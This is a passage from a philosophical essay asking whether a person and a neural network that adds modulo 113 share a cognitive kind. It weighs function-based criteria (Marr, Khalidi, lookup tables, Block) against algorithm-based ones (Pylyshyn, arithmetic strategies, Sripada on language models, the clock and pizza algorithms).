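The modular addition network raises the same problem. Its symbol *n* could stand for the remainder when 4 to the power *n* is divided by 227, instead of for the number *n*. The symbols would then stand for the 113 non-zero squares modulo 227, and the network would multiply them. Symbols 2 and 3, for example, would stand for 16 and 64. Their product is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 116 when divided by 227, and symbol 5 stands for 116. Nothing in the weights determines whether the network adds small numbers or multiplies squares. Egan could treat functions that differ only by relabelling as one computation, but then OR and AND would also be one computation. So would adding modulo 113 and multiplying these squares modulo 227, even though a person who can do the first may never have attempted the second.

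### The environmental reading

Shagrir and Bechtel argue that Marr's interpreters, Egan included, have neglected the "why". They explain its role with stereo vision, where the brain has to work out which points in the two eyes' images belong together. If each eye sees four dots, there are sixteen possible pairs, only four of which are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a set of pairs in which each dot has at most one partner and the offset between partners changes smoothly almost everywhere.

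That pairing is right because of facts about the world rather than anything in the two images. A point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and matter comes in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, in which the offset would change abruptly almost everywhere. A brain that computed the same function there would not match the images correctly, so the function would no longer be a way of seeing depth. Shagrir (2010) had argued in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* that the "why" explains the function's suitability by showing that relations among the representing cells resemble relations among the things they represent. The resemblance need not be perfect, since Shagrir and Bechtel also allow rules of thumb that work only because the world usually fits them.

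On this reading, it matters which person the network is compared with. A nurse who gives a dose at 22:00 and must repeat it eight hours later adds modulo 24, because the clock returns to the same figure once a day. A network trained modulo 24 could match her answers, but it would receive only bare symbols and a record of which symbol goes with each pair. Modular addition is the right function for it because the researchers generated the record that way. So the nurse and the network compute the same function for different reasons. A person who works out 87 + 64 modulo 113 because an experimenter asked her to is closer to the 2023 network, since both answers are right only because they follow a rule that somebody chose. She would be closer still if she were filling in a table of made-up symbols without knowing that it involved arithmetic.

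It would be odd, though, if the nurse's capacity for clock sums became a different kind of capacity whenever she turned from the drug chart to a puzzle book. She presumably uses the same skills for both, and what a psychologist learned from one would apply to the other. A looser statement of the reason, such as "because the quantities repeat after a fixed number of steps", would cover both of her uses, but it would also cover the network. Marr's "why" explains a computation's success in a particular setting but includes no rule for how broadly to describe that setting when comparing two systems.

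### The historical reading

Khalidi illustrates the computational level with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A theory at this level would describe what the monkeys see or hear and which call they make in response. It would also explain why they have calls for these particular predators, including the selection pressures that might have produced the system. On his view, such a system's function depends on what it does now and, in some cases, on what natural selection favoured it for doing. In a note, he mentions the philosopher Justin Garson's version of this idea, on which a trait can also get its function by being retained over alternatives during trial-and-error learning. Training a neural network fits that description fairly well, because it repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors.

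One advantage of determining functions by history is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A heart that has stopped beating is still for pumping blood, and a person who gets 87 + 64 modulo 113 wrong is still trying to add. Similarly, early in training, when the network had memorized its training pairs and did badly on new ones, it may already have had the function of adding modulo 113, which it later learned to perform.

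But the training history doesn't quite single out modular addition. The network trained on about 3,830 pairs, so any rule that gave the right answers for those pairs and arbitrary answers for the other 8,940 or so would have made the same training errors. Each remaining pair has 113 possible answers, so there are roughly 113^8,940 such rules. The training pairs correspond to the past sums in Kripke's story. Weight decay, not the record of errors, tipped the network towards modular addition. Saying that the researchers intended modular addition appeals to their purpose, not to the errors that shaped the network.

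Evolution did not select anyone for adding modulo 113, so the person's history is different again. She learned to count and add ordinary quantities in school, and applies those skills to a new rule when somebody explains it. The two functions are the same if described broadly as "giving the right modular sum", but not if the description includes what each system learned from and for what purpose. Khalidi allows both kinds of classification for different purposes, noting that aeroplane wings and bird wings are grouped together in some inquiries and separately in others.

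### Khalidi's argument

Khalidi has an argument for locating cognitive kinds at the computational level. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this.

1. Computational explanations in cognitive science succeed. The theory of vervet calls explains a good deal without describing the steps in a monkey's head.
2. They succeed because there are "relatively self-contained causal processes" in the cognitive domain, which can be understood somewhat independently of the algorithms and physical structures beneath them.
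3. Kinds are groupings that reflect the causal structure of the world, so cognitive kinds are to be found among these processes.
4. What makes such a process the process it is, is its function, that is, what it does in solving a problem. The function depends on the surroundings and often on history.
5. So cognitive kinds belong to the computational level, and function, surroundings and history determine what they are.

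The claim that computing the same thing is sufficient requires a further premise, that two systems with the same function belong to the same kind whatever their algorithms. Khalidi accepts that systems that work differently can have the same cognitive function, and that artificially intelligent systems can form real kinds. He doesn't discuss whether a person and a trained network ever share a kind.

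The argument depends mostly on its second step, and a computational explanation can succeed for a less interesting reason. An account of why a shop needs addition explains a cash register's behaviour very well because engineers built the register to meet that need, and any working register would meet it. The 2023 network is a useful test of self-containment. Its answers to the training pairs stayed correct while its workings changed, so a description of what it computed on those pairs was independent of what went on inside. For the same reason, that description was useless for predicting when the network would start answering new pairs correctly.

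### Objections and replies

Step 5 concludes that cognitive kinds belong to the computational level because, according to step 4, function makes a cognitive process what it is. Weiskopf objects that defining processes by function does not single out any one level. Cognitive scientists also define algorithms and representations by what they do, leaving aside most physical detail, and even some neural descriptions are abstract in this way. He thinks that if one level has to be the cognitive one, the algorithmic level is at least as good a candidate as the computational level, and he argues for it using research on concepts.

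Weiskopf also thinks that Khalidi's view leaves no room for cognitive processes. At the computational level, Marr's theory of stereo vision specifies two input images, an output, and the principles that connect them, but no steps in between. If cognition consists of what that level describes, "there are no strictly cognitive processes", and nobody can causally explain thought or behaviour in cognitive terms. For example, models that treat thinking as ideal reasoning with probabilities specify which conclusion the evidence supports, but many different procedures could approximate that reasoning, each with its own pattern of slowness and failure.

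Khalidi plainly doesn't want this result, because he counts learning and memory retrieval as cognitive processes. He could say that we can identify a process by what it accomplishes, much as people talked sensibly about digestion long before they knew any of its chemistry. That seems right, but the difficulty returns when we consider mistakes. Khalidi says a computational theory of vervet calls would explain "types and rates of errors", whereas Marr thought a system's errors were mainly evidence about its algorithm. Some error rates do follow from the task. If a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a missed leopard means death, a monkey should raise many false alarms. But the mistakes we should expect from the 2023 network follow from its frequencies. Answers one place off are among the least likely, and no description of the task would predict that pattern.

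Drayson has two main objections. First, she says in *Marr's Levels and Ontology* that most people treat the levels as methods for describing a system, so a good description at one level need not correspond to a separate part of reality. Some who build idealized probabilistic models treat them purely as useful instruments. Second, she sets Egan's view against Khalidi's. If the function is purely mathematical, then an outsider has added the meaningful description that Khalidi uses to place a capacity in its kind. Khalidi replies beneath her piece that history and surroundings make the meaningful description determinate. He adds that scientists need this description to explain and predict, and he takes the classifications that scientists need to be our best guide to what exists. A supporter of Egan could accept all of this except the claim about what exists.

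Drayson also objects that most of Khalidi's examples come from central thinking, which draws on everything a person knows, and that such capacities are the hardest to specify exactly. Modular addition can be written in one line, but nobody has a comparable formula for understanding a joke or judging a friend's motives, so "computes the same thing" has no exact meaning to test for these capacities. Khalidi answers that several of his examples, such as biases and rules of thumb, are fairly specialized, and that computational accounts of concepts and of memory for events are not too hard to give.

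He has some support from Jurjako (2025), who in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis* disputes José Luis Bermúdez's claim that the levels fit only specialized, self-contained systems. Jurjako argues that there are usable models of less specialized capacities, and even offers a function for the mind as a whole. He takes it from active inference, a theory on which living things act and perceive so as to keep their surprise low. That may show that the levels apply widely, but it is less help in deciding whether two minds share a particular capacity, since on this theory they would have the same overall function whatever their abilities.

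Khalidi also concedes to Drayson that cognition is only one of the domains at the computational level. Marr devised the levels for vision, which Khalidi's book had set aside as perception and not cognition. Khalidi now says cognition is distinguished by individuals flexibly processing information, solving problems, performing tasks and manipulating their surroundings. The 2023 network processes information and performs a task, but it isn't flexible, because it cannot take in a different modulus or a third number. By this test it has no cognitive capacities. It could compute exactly what a person computes, for the same reason and with a similar history, and still not share a cognitive kind with her. So even on Khalidi's view, computing the same thing is enough for two systems to share a cognitive kind only if both are already cognitive.

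Ward's objection in *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds* concerns the role of history. She grants that memory for events may have evolved for a purpose, but denies that the purpose is part of what makes it that kind of memory. Some brain systems have evolved purposes too, and Khalidi still classifies them by what is in the head. False memories are another problem for him, because he characterizes states of event memory by their link to past episodes, yet accepts that a false memory, which has no such link, is one of them. Khalidi replies that it is one because the person's capacity for event memory produced it. Ward answers that this is a weaker kind of history, since it can take place entirely inside the head. A burst of neural firing might likewise count as the burst it is because of where in the brain it started, which would make Khalidi's contrast between cognitive and neural kinds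 harder to maintain. A review of his book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science makes the same point, observing that a human brain is a primate brain because of its evolutionary past.

Artificial networks make it easy to separate a capacity's history from how it works now. Suppose an engineer sets a network's weights by hand, using the trigonometric formulas, and happens to arrive at exactly the weights that another network learned in training. The two networks would respond identically to every input and every kind of damage. If history is part of what makes a capacity the kind it is, they could still differ in kind, even though everything an experimenter learned about how one works would hold for the other. Khalidi can avoid this result by relying on what the networks do now, since he also allows functions of that sort. But then history is optional, and the historical reading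 is no longer distinct from the others.

### A table of every answer

A lookup table is the simplest way to give all the right answers. To add modulo 113, it needs 113 rows, 113 columns and the correct sum in each of the 12,769 cells. Given 87 and 64, it returns the value stored in row 87, column 64, which is 38. Each answer fits in seven bits, so the whole table takes up about 11 kilobytes. The 2023 network is much larger, with more than 150,000 learned weights, so the table can't be dismissed because of its size.

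On the mathematical reading, the table computes the same function as the person and the network. The environmental reading doesn't exclude the table, because its answers suit any task that the person's answers suit. The historical reading doesn't exclude it either, because whoever compiled the table wanted it to give modular sums. So if computing the same thing is enough, the table shares a cognitive kind with a person who adds.

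Most people would say that the table doesn't add, and that whoever filled it in did the adding. Storing answers isn't enough to show this, because adults also remember that 3 and 4 make 7, and no one concludes that they can't add. A better reason for separating the table from the person is that hardly anything learned about one applies to the other. A wrong cell in the table makes one sum wrong, whereas a person who forgets to carry gets a whole family of sums wrong, and the network does worse on sums of every kind without one of its key frequencies. Teaching a person to add modulo 113 also makes her better at adding modulo 114, but the table is no help with that.

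Ned Block made the best-known argument of this type in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against a descendant of Alan Turing's test, the proposal that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one's partner types. Two people could type only finitely many strings in, say, an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones and store them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. After the judge's answer, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine responds sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks that it has about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that intelligence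 depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

Nobody could build Block's machine. An hour of typing at 100 words a minute is 6,000 words, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10 to the power 24,000 strings of that length, against roughly 10 to the power 80 atoms in the observable universe. Even if only a tiny fraction of the strings make sense, the list wouldn't fit in the universe. Block thought this didn't matter, because his opponents were defining intelligence, and a definition has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. Khalidi, however, explicitly denies that the properties of a kind have to go together in every possible world, so he can say that a machine that couldn't exist doesn't threaten his causal classification of things that do. The modular table is a harder case for him, because anyone with a laptop could make it.

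One reply to the table is that the person can add any two whole numbers, so her function has unlimited inputs, while any table is finite. But she has limits too, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. Linguists would answer that a person's competence should not be confused with the limits of her memory and patience. This distinction is Noam Chomsky's, and Marr compares it to his own distinction between what a system computes and how. We still need a reason to ignore her limits and not the table's. The natural reason is that she has a procedure, adding column by column, that would keep working if she had more paper and time, while a bigger table would need new answers from somewhere else. That is a good reason, but it depends on her algorithm and not just on the function she computes.

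The reply would also rule out the 2023 network. Addition modulo 113, defined on the numbers 0 to 112, has no further inputs, so the table covers all of it. The table falls short only if the person's real capacity is more general, covering every modulus and numbers of any length. The network falls short of that capacity just as badly. If unlimited inputs are what matter, the network does not perform the same computation as the person by a different algorithm, so it cannot test the computation criterion.

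Another reply starts from Marr's own chart, where he asks about the goal of a computation, why it is appropriate, and "the logic of the strategy by which it can be carried out". The lookup table has no strategy beyond storing every answer, so perhaps it already fails at the computational level. That depends on whether Marr meant a strategy the system itself uses. In his theory of stereo vision, much of the logic consists of facts about the world, such as that surfaces are mostly smooth, which explain why a certain pairing of points in the two images is correct. Facts about addition modulo 113 likewise explain why the table's entries are correct, and they hold whether or not the table uses them.

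But Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and colleague, described the computational theory as identifying "valid assumptions about the environment that are incorporated into the computation", and the table incorporates none. Any cell could be changed without affecting the others, so nothing in the table depends on the fact that sums wrap round. The person and the network both use that fact. She subtracts 113 because doing so leaves the answer unchanged modulo 113, and the network turns numbers into angles, which wrap round by themselves. This interpretation also groups together Marr and Poggio's two stereo algorithms, which rely on the same assumptions about surfaces, and it would separate the 2023 network at the end of training from the same network at its memorizing stage.

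This seems to me the most promising defence of the computation criterion against the table, but it makes the criterion hard to apply from outside. The person, the network and the table give identical answers, so an observer has to look inside to find out which of them use the wrap-around. There is also no agreed way to decide when two systems use the same strategy. The person and the network share a strategy if it is described as "use the fact that adding 113 changes nothing", but not if it is described as "add the digits, then subtract 113 when the total is too large".

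## Is using the same algorithm required?

Even if the person and the 2023 network broadly share a strategy, they take different steps, so under the algorithm criterion they have different kinds of capacity. Zenon Pylyshyn developed the best-known version of this criterion in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), a book about when a computer program explains how people think. In his terms, the network is at best weakly equivalent to the person. Pylyshyn thought that a program could explain a person's thinking only if it was strongly equivalent to her, with the same algorithm and functional architecture.

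### Functional architecture and Pylyshyn's tests

An algorithm is a series of basic operations, so comparing two algorithms requires knowing which operations are basic for each system. Pylyshyn included these operations in what he called functional architecture. Suppose two computers store the same list of names and phone numbers. To look up a number, one reads down the list until it finds the name. The other calculates a storage location from the letters of the name and goes straight there. Fetching the number is a single step for the second computer, but for the first it is a routine that takes longer as the list grows. The two can give identical answers while running different algorithms.

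Pylyshyn's evidence for strong equivalence came partly from response times. The computer's times must grow in the same way as a person's when problems get bigger, but they don't need to match, since a computer may be a million times faster. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorize up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. A computer that looked up the digit directly by its memory address would take the same time for every list, so it would fail the comparison even if it never made a mistake.

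Response times can rule out an algorithm more easily than they can establish one. Sternberg found that the time people took to decide whether a digit was on a memorized list rose in a straight line with the list's length, and he concluded that they check the digits one after another. Later work showed that checking them all at once, with attention spread more thinly over longer lists, could produce the same straight line.

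Pylyshyn's other test concerns beliefs and goals. If changing what people believe or want changes a process in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal, he called the process cognitively penetrable and counted it as something people do with their knowledge, not as part of the functional architecture. His main case was mental imagery. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had people memorize a map of an island and then shift their attention between places on the imagined map. The shift took longer when the places were farther apart, and Kosslyn inferred that mental images have something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer journeys take longer and were acting this out. When he and Liam Bannon asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another at the same moment, the effect of distance disappeared, which should not have happened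 if the effect came from a built-in property of images.

The 2023 network has no beliefs and receives no instructions, so only the test of response times applies to it. Even that test is a poor fit, because the network does the same amount of work for every pair of numbers. Both tests are useful for large language models, which do take instructions.

It is hard to say how closely a program has to match a person. Pylyshyn observed in 1979 that if we place no restrictions on a model, any suitably programmed computer will do, and if we place every possible restriction on it, the result is a complete human being. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* and conclude that models lie on a continuum. They rate a model on how closely its structure, not just its function, follows human cognition, how general it is, and how well its performance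 matches people's.

Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and its developers saw its success as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues call the move from human-level performance to human-like mechanisms an "ascription fallacy". Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we would expect it to match them whatever its internal mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues also report that other language models, given only a description of one decision task's structure, fitted people's choices on it about as well as Centaur did. This is good evidence that the fit doesn't depend on anything special to Centaur, but weaker evidence that Centaur's mechanism differs from people's, because the comparison didn't examine the human mechanism directly.

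### A standard based on process

The looser standard that Richardson and colleagues propose is easier to follow under the name "process standard". Its seven features are:

- trial and revision, which means making many attempts and improving them through failure;
- extension in time, or returning to the same material on different occasions and building on earlier attempts;
- engagement with uncertainty, which includes noticing that a problem is badly specified and not settling on an answer too soon;
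- feedback from the medium, when a proof, a canvas or a set of data resists and changes the course of the work;
- framing, or judging which problems and which moves are worth pursuing;
- accountability to other people, who can dispute the answer or the way of posing the question;
- formation, when the work changes how the solver approaches the next problem.

Two systems meet the process standard fully when all seven features match, even if one is a brain and the other a computer chip.

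One attraction is that an investigator can check the features by watching a solver work, without examining its internals. For example, they can pose a question that lacks the information needed to answer it and see whether the solver notices. Richardson and colleagues cite a study by Rmus and colleagues in which measures of process on thirty tasks distinguished people from AI agents even where both performed equally well.

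The process standard is much less useful for arithmetic. A person who works out 87 + 64 modulo 113 in a few seconds makes no drafts, consults nobody and doesn't reconsider the question. She shows almost none of the seven features, and neither does the network, so the standard gives no reason to classify them together or separately. The standard also applies to much more than people and machines. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site and in a slime mould building a transport network. Some general findings about search may hold for both bees and mathematicians, but few findings about how a mathematician proves a theorem would apply to a slime mould. The seven features look more like a description of good problem-solving than a test for whether two systems share a particular capacity.

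### The case from category learning

Weiskopf supports the algorithmic level with research on how people learn categories. Suppose objects have six features, each present or absent. Most objects in category A have at most one feature, and most in category B have at least five. One member of A is an exception with five features. A learner might store a prototype of each category, which summarizes its typical member, and sort objects by which prototype they resemble more. She would keep putting the exception in B however often she saw it. Another learner might store the individual examples she has seen, and she would correctly put the exception in A because she remembers it.

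In 1998, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda reported that people learning categories often start with prototypes and shift towards stored examples. Thomas Griffiths and his colleagues later built a computational model of when such a shift makes sense. It groups objects into clusters and builds categories from them. The model becomes a prototype theory when each category has one cluster, and a theory of stored examples when each object has its own. Two adjustable numbers determine how many clusters a category has and how freely categories share them. The version that best fitted human learning could add clusters as the data required but never shared them between categories. Given many typical objects and one oddity, it began with a single cluster for each category and later added another. It did better than a learner that used only prototypes or only stored examples.

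This model explains why a sensible learner would switch, given certain assumptions about the environment. It doesn't specify what the learner stores or how she uses it. A new cluster might correspond to a remembered picture, a list of features, or a rule with an exception attached. Weiskopf points out that researchers settle these questions by testing algorithmic theories, and that the existence of both methods was part of what the computational model had to explain. So in this case, the computational level depends on the algorithmic level for what it explains.

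I accept all of that as a reason why psychologists can't study cognition at the computational level alone. But it doesn't follow that two learners must use the same algorithm to share a cognitive kind, and the example is some evidence against this. Someone who begins with prototypes and ends with stored examples has changed her algorithm within a single session. If each algorithm defines its own kind, her capacity to learn categories changed kind partway through. A supporter of the algorithm criterion could treat the switch as part of one longer algorithm, which stores typical members first and exceptions when they keep causing mistakes. That works, but it makes whether two learners share a kind depend on how long a stretch of behaviour the algorithm has to cover.

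### Errors, speed and transfer

A more direct argument for the algorithm criterion starts from the purpose of cognitive kinds, which is to let findings about some members carry over to others. Psychologists mostly want to know which problems people get wrong, how long they take, and how practice on one problem affects another, all of which depend heavily on the procedure people use. If two systems give the same answers by different procedures, few of these findings about one will hold for the other, so grouping them together is of little use.

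Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr collected useful data on people doing a slightly different task from adding modulo 113. Participants judged statements such as "51 and 19 are equivalent modulo 4". To check this statement, they had to subtract 19 from 51 and see whether the result, 32, divides evenly by 4. The subtraction requires borrowing, and people must keep the intermediate result in mind while they divide.

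In three experiments that Beilock and Carr published with Catherine Kulp and Lauren Holt in 2004, pressure to do well lowered performance only on unpractised problems that put a heavy load on working memory, which holds information during a calculation. Pressure did no harm once people had practised such problems until they remembered the answers. Practising the method was not enough. In one experiment, performance still fell on demanding problems that participants had seen once or twice, but not on those they had seen 50 times. A 2005 study found that pressure hurt the people with the most working memory, who lost their usual advantage on the hardest problems.

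For addition modulo 113, these results suggest that a person should be slower and less reliable when she has to carry, and again when the total passes 112 and she has to subtract. The second condition holds for 6,328 of the 12,769 pairs. Nothing in the trigonometric algorithm corresponds to either condition. In the algorithm's ideal form, a candidate answer's score depends only on its distance from the right answer. So 5 + 4 and 87 + 64 produce the same scores, shifted to center on a different answer, and every pair is equally hard. A trained network departs a little from this ideal, but there is no reason to expect the departures to depend on whether a sum requires carrying.

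| | Person who adds and subtracts | Trigonometric network |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Measured on the related task: pressure harms demanding problems. Inferred here: slower with carries and with totals above 112 | Inferred from the algorithm: no pair harder than another |
| Numbers outside past practice | Inferred: the same procedure works, with some mistakes | Measured: nearly 100% correct on the pairs kept back from training |
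| Repeated practice | Measured on the related task: answers come from memory and resist pressure | Measured: memorized answers come first and then disappear |
| A new modulus | Inferred: she subtracts a different number | No way to take one in, so it would need new training |

The row on repeated practice shows the most surprising contrast. People began with a general procedure and ended up remembering particular answers, whereas the network began by remembering answers and ended with a general procedure. Predictions based on the psychology of practice would therefore get the network's sequence backwards. The two look alike only in the row on new numbers, where both can handle pairs they have not met, which a lookup table of the training pairs could not do. So a few findings do carry over without a shared algorithm, and the argument from prediction seems to support treating similarity of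 algorithm as a matter of degree more than requiring the same algorithm.

Comparing algorithms alone leaves out the functional architecture. A person using a written method for adding will be slow and prone to losing carries, while a cash register using the same method will be fast, and exact because it stores carries reliably. Many predictions about speed and error require knowing both the algorithm and the architecture, as Pylyshyn's own standard implies.

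### How differently people add

If sharing an algorithm is necessary for sharing a cognitive kind, people often don't share a kind with one another, even when they add single-digit numbers. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman measured how long people took to do these sums. For young schoolchildren, the time grew by about 400 milliseconds for each extra unit in the smaller number. This fits counting up from the larger number, so that 8 + 3 takes three counts. For adults, the increase was only about 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for silent counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer and count in about one trial in 20, which would produce an average increase of 20 milliseconds.

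Averages of this kind can hide what individuals do. In a 1987 study, Robert Siegler asked children after each sum how they had worked it out. Their average times again suggested that they counted up from the larger number, but they reported doing so on only a little over a third of trials. They remembered the answer about as often, and on the remaining trials they counted from one, guessed, or broke the sum into easier parts, for example by turning 9 + 4 into 10 + 3. Adults also mix methods. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and her colleagues, university students reported remembering the answer to simple additions on only about 70% of trials.

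People who learn on an abacus add in yet another way. The beads in each column are worth either one or five. To add 4 to 3, a user who has too few ones left adds a five and takes away a one. Skilled users can do this on an imagined abacus. James Stigler found in 1984 that abacus-trained children in Taiwan often gave answers that were wrong by five in some column, as if they had lost track of a five-bead. American students, who had not learned the method, made this mistake less often.

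If sharing a cognitive kind strictly requires using the same algorithm, then a person adding on an abacus and a person adding with pencil and paper belong to different kinds, as do a child who counts to find 4 + 3 and a child who remembers the answer. Even a single child would change kinds if she counted in the morning and remembered the answer in the afternoon. Yet psychologists generalize quite successfully about children learning to add, and their generalizations cover all of these methods.

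Pylyshyn's partial answer is that people largely share a functional architecture, while the algorithms that run on it vary with what they have learned. A psychologist could model each arithmetic strategy separately and still appeal to one shared memory system to explain why everyone finds long sums hard. But on this view, the shared architecture unites the human cases despite the differences in their algorithms.

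Another reply is that kinds are nested. Counting up, remembering and breaking a sum into parts would be narrow kinds inside the broader kind of human arithmetic, much as species belong to a genus. Findings about dropped carries would apply to people who add in columns, and findings about practice would apply to everyone who learns to add. This fits the way psychologists work. In the model that Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed in 1984, a child first tries to remember an answer and falls back on counting if none comes to mind strongly enough. Each answer she reaches by counting strengthens her memory of it, which makes her more likely to remember it next time. This suggests that the strategies belong to one broader kind because a single learning process produces them and moves the child from one to another.

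The nested picture seems right, but it means that membership of the broader kind can't require using the same steps, so something other than the algorithm has to decide whether the network belongs. If giving correct sums is enough, the lookup table belongs after all. If membership requires several strategies that support one another through practice, as with the children Siegler studied, the network and a cash register are both excluded, and a person who had learned only one method would be a borderline case. Nesting explains how people can use different algorithms and still share a kind, but it doesn't settle which machines share that kind with them.

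### Sripada's case for language models

Large language models are better candidates for a match with human processing than the 2023 network. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued in 2026 that they are our "cognitive cousins". He developed the case partly with the psychologist Richard Lewis and presented it on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. He thinks researchers should compare mechanisms, because tallying similarities and differences in behaviour will never settle the matter, and he doesn't rest his case on the models' fluent answers.

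Sripada's leading example is the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Psychologists study it with the Stroop task, in which people might see the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink colour. Reading is so practised that the word interferes with naming the colour. Sripada claims that language models have a similar division. In what he calls in-weight processing, a model can complete "Michael Jordan plays…" almost directly from facts stored in its weights. In in-context processing, it builds up an answer from a pattern or rule in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

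To make habit and rule conflict, Sripada's laboratory gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a text stating that a crayon is red and asking what to say about its colour. The automatic continuation is "red", but the researchers then added a rule that swapped the colours. Sripada reports separate causal pathways for the automatic answer and the rule. Further training on the automatic answer had the predicted effects. A very long rule, which would also burden a person, weakened the rule's pathway and impaired performance only when the rule conflicted with the habit. Because the model had learned only to predict the next word, Sripada concludes that this kind of training can produce the division without evolution.

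The other part of Sripada's case is that transformers are organized like production systems, which cognitive scientists such as Allen Newell and John Anderson used to model the mind in the 1970s and 1980s. A production system has a central record of its current state, similar to working memory, and a large set of if-then rules. A tea-making robot, for example, might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it", and it applies whichever fits the state of the kitchen. In a transformer, each layer adds a small change to a running record called the residual stream. An attention head compares a "query" from the current word with a "key" from each earlier word and adds the earlier word's "value" in proportion to the match. This amounts to a rule of the form "to the extent that this matches, add that", and the neuron layers have the same form. Sripada acknowledges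 that engineers built in the residual stream, so the model did not learn that part of the organization.

Sripada also cites research by Lewis's group on reading. In *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Sutton reports the group's finding that patterns in how transformers retrieve earlier words predict how long readers look at particular words, even though the models were not trained on eye movements. In a study from outside the group, *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught a rule to 530 people and to transformers. When they varied how diverse or repetitive the examples were, people and networks responded in very similar ways, both in applying the rule to new cases and in recalling old ones.

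Other comparisons are less favourable. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models text versions of standard psychological tests and found that their accuracy on the Stroop task fell from 92.6% to 55.5% when word and colour conflicted, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Any system with a strong habit and a contrary instruction might show some interference, so its size matters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models pictures of coloured words and found that the interference persisted when the question changed, but that its size depended on how specific the question was. By Pylyshyn's test, the part of the interference that a more specific question removes is unlikely to come from the functional architecture.

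Models and people also differ in memory. In *CogBattery*, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on their first try, against 7.2 for people, and did not improve with repetition, because the list stayed in their input. *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) reports the related criticism that models' short-term memory loses nothing. A model can therefore recall the first and last words of a list better than the middle ones, as people do, without having the limits that psychologists use to explain this pattern in people. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) compares attention with memory retrieval in ACT-R, Anderson's production-system theory, but does not assume that the mechanisms are the same.

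Even if Sripada is right about the organization, that is only part of strong equivalence. He notes that a production system can compute anything that any computer can, so two systems with this form can still use very different rules. The 2023 network is also a transformer, and by his argument it counts as something like a production system, yet it adds in a way that no person does on paper. He has described something closer to a shared functional architecture, and a loose one, since ACT-R applies one rule at a time while a transformer applies thousands at once.

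Sripada could reply that modular addition is the kind of task on which we should expect people and networks to differ. He draws on a proposal that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call contravariance, which holds that the harder and more general a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more likely different systems are to solve it in the same way. Sripada adds that a shared architecture narrows the possible solutions further. On this view, a network that only fills in a table of sums is under little pressure to work as people do, whereas a model that has to predict all kinds of text is under a great deal.

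Contravariance predicts that larger and more capable models will be more like people, but the results in *CogBattery* are mixed. Models with 27 billion or more parameters showed much less excess interference on the Stroop task. On a test of holding back a response, however, none of the nine models of that size ever responded when it shouldn't have, while people did so 21% of the time. Perhaps the larger models are getting better at both tasks. Improvement makes models look more human on the Stroop task, where people rarely make mistakes, but less human on the other test.

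## When do two networks use the same algorithm?

Contravariance is a claim about how many solutions a task has, and counting solutions requires a rule for when two are the same. The algorithm criterion needs such a rule too, because representations and steps can be described in more or less detail. A cash register that carries in decimal and one that carries in binary both add column by column from the right, so they share an algorithm unless the description specifies which digits they use. The level of detail hardly matters when comparing a person adding on paper with the 2023 network, because their methods differ under almost any description, but it matters a great deal when comparing two networks that learned the same sums.

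### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two designs of small transformer to add modulo 59. The first was a standard transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. In the second, they fixed the attention so that every head gave both numbers equal weight. Both designs could reach perfect accuracy, and both placed the numbers on circles, as the trigonometric algorithm does, but they differed in the steps that followed.

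The trigonometric algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock", relies on attention to multiply sines and cosines. With a fixed weighting, attention can only add, so the other design takes the points for *a* and *b* on the circle and finds their midpoint.

School trigonometry gives the position of that halfway point. Let *x* be the angle of *a* and *y* the angle of *b*. Let *m* be their average, (*x* + *y*)/2, and *h* half their difference, (*x* − *y*)/2, so that *x* = *m* + *h* and *y* = *m* − *h*. Then cos *x* is cos *m* cos *h* − sin *m* sin *h*, and cos *y* is the same with a plus sign. Adding them cancels the sines:

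cos *x* + cos *y* = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) cos((*x* + *y*)/2)

sin *x* + sin *y* = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) sin((*x* + *y*)/2)

Halving both gives the coordinates of the halfway point. It lies in the direction of the average angle, at a distance of cos((*x* − *y*)/2) from the centre, where a negative distance means the opposite direction. The halfway points of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one straight line through the centre. The region nearest to each answer's line is a pair of opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this method the "pizza".

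On a dial with seven marks, for example, four pairs of numbers add up to 2 modulo 7. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line through 51.4 and 231.4 degrees, but at very different distances from the centre.

| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
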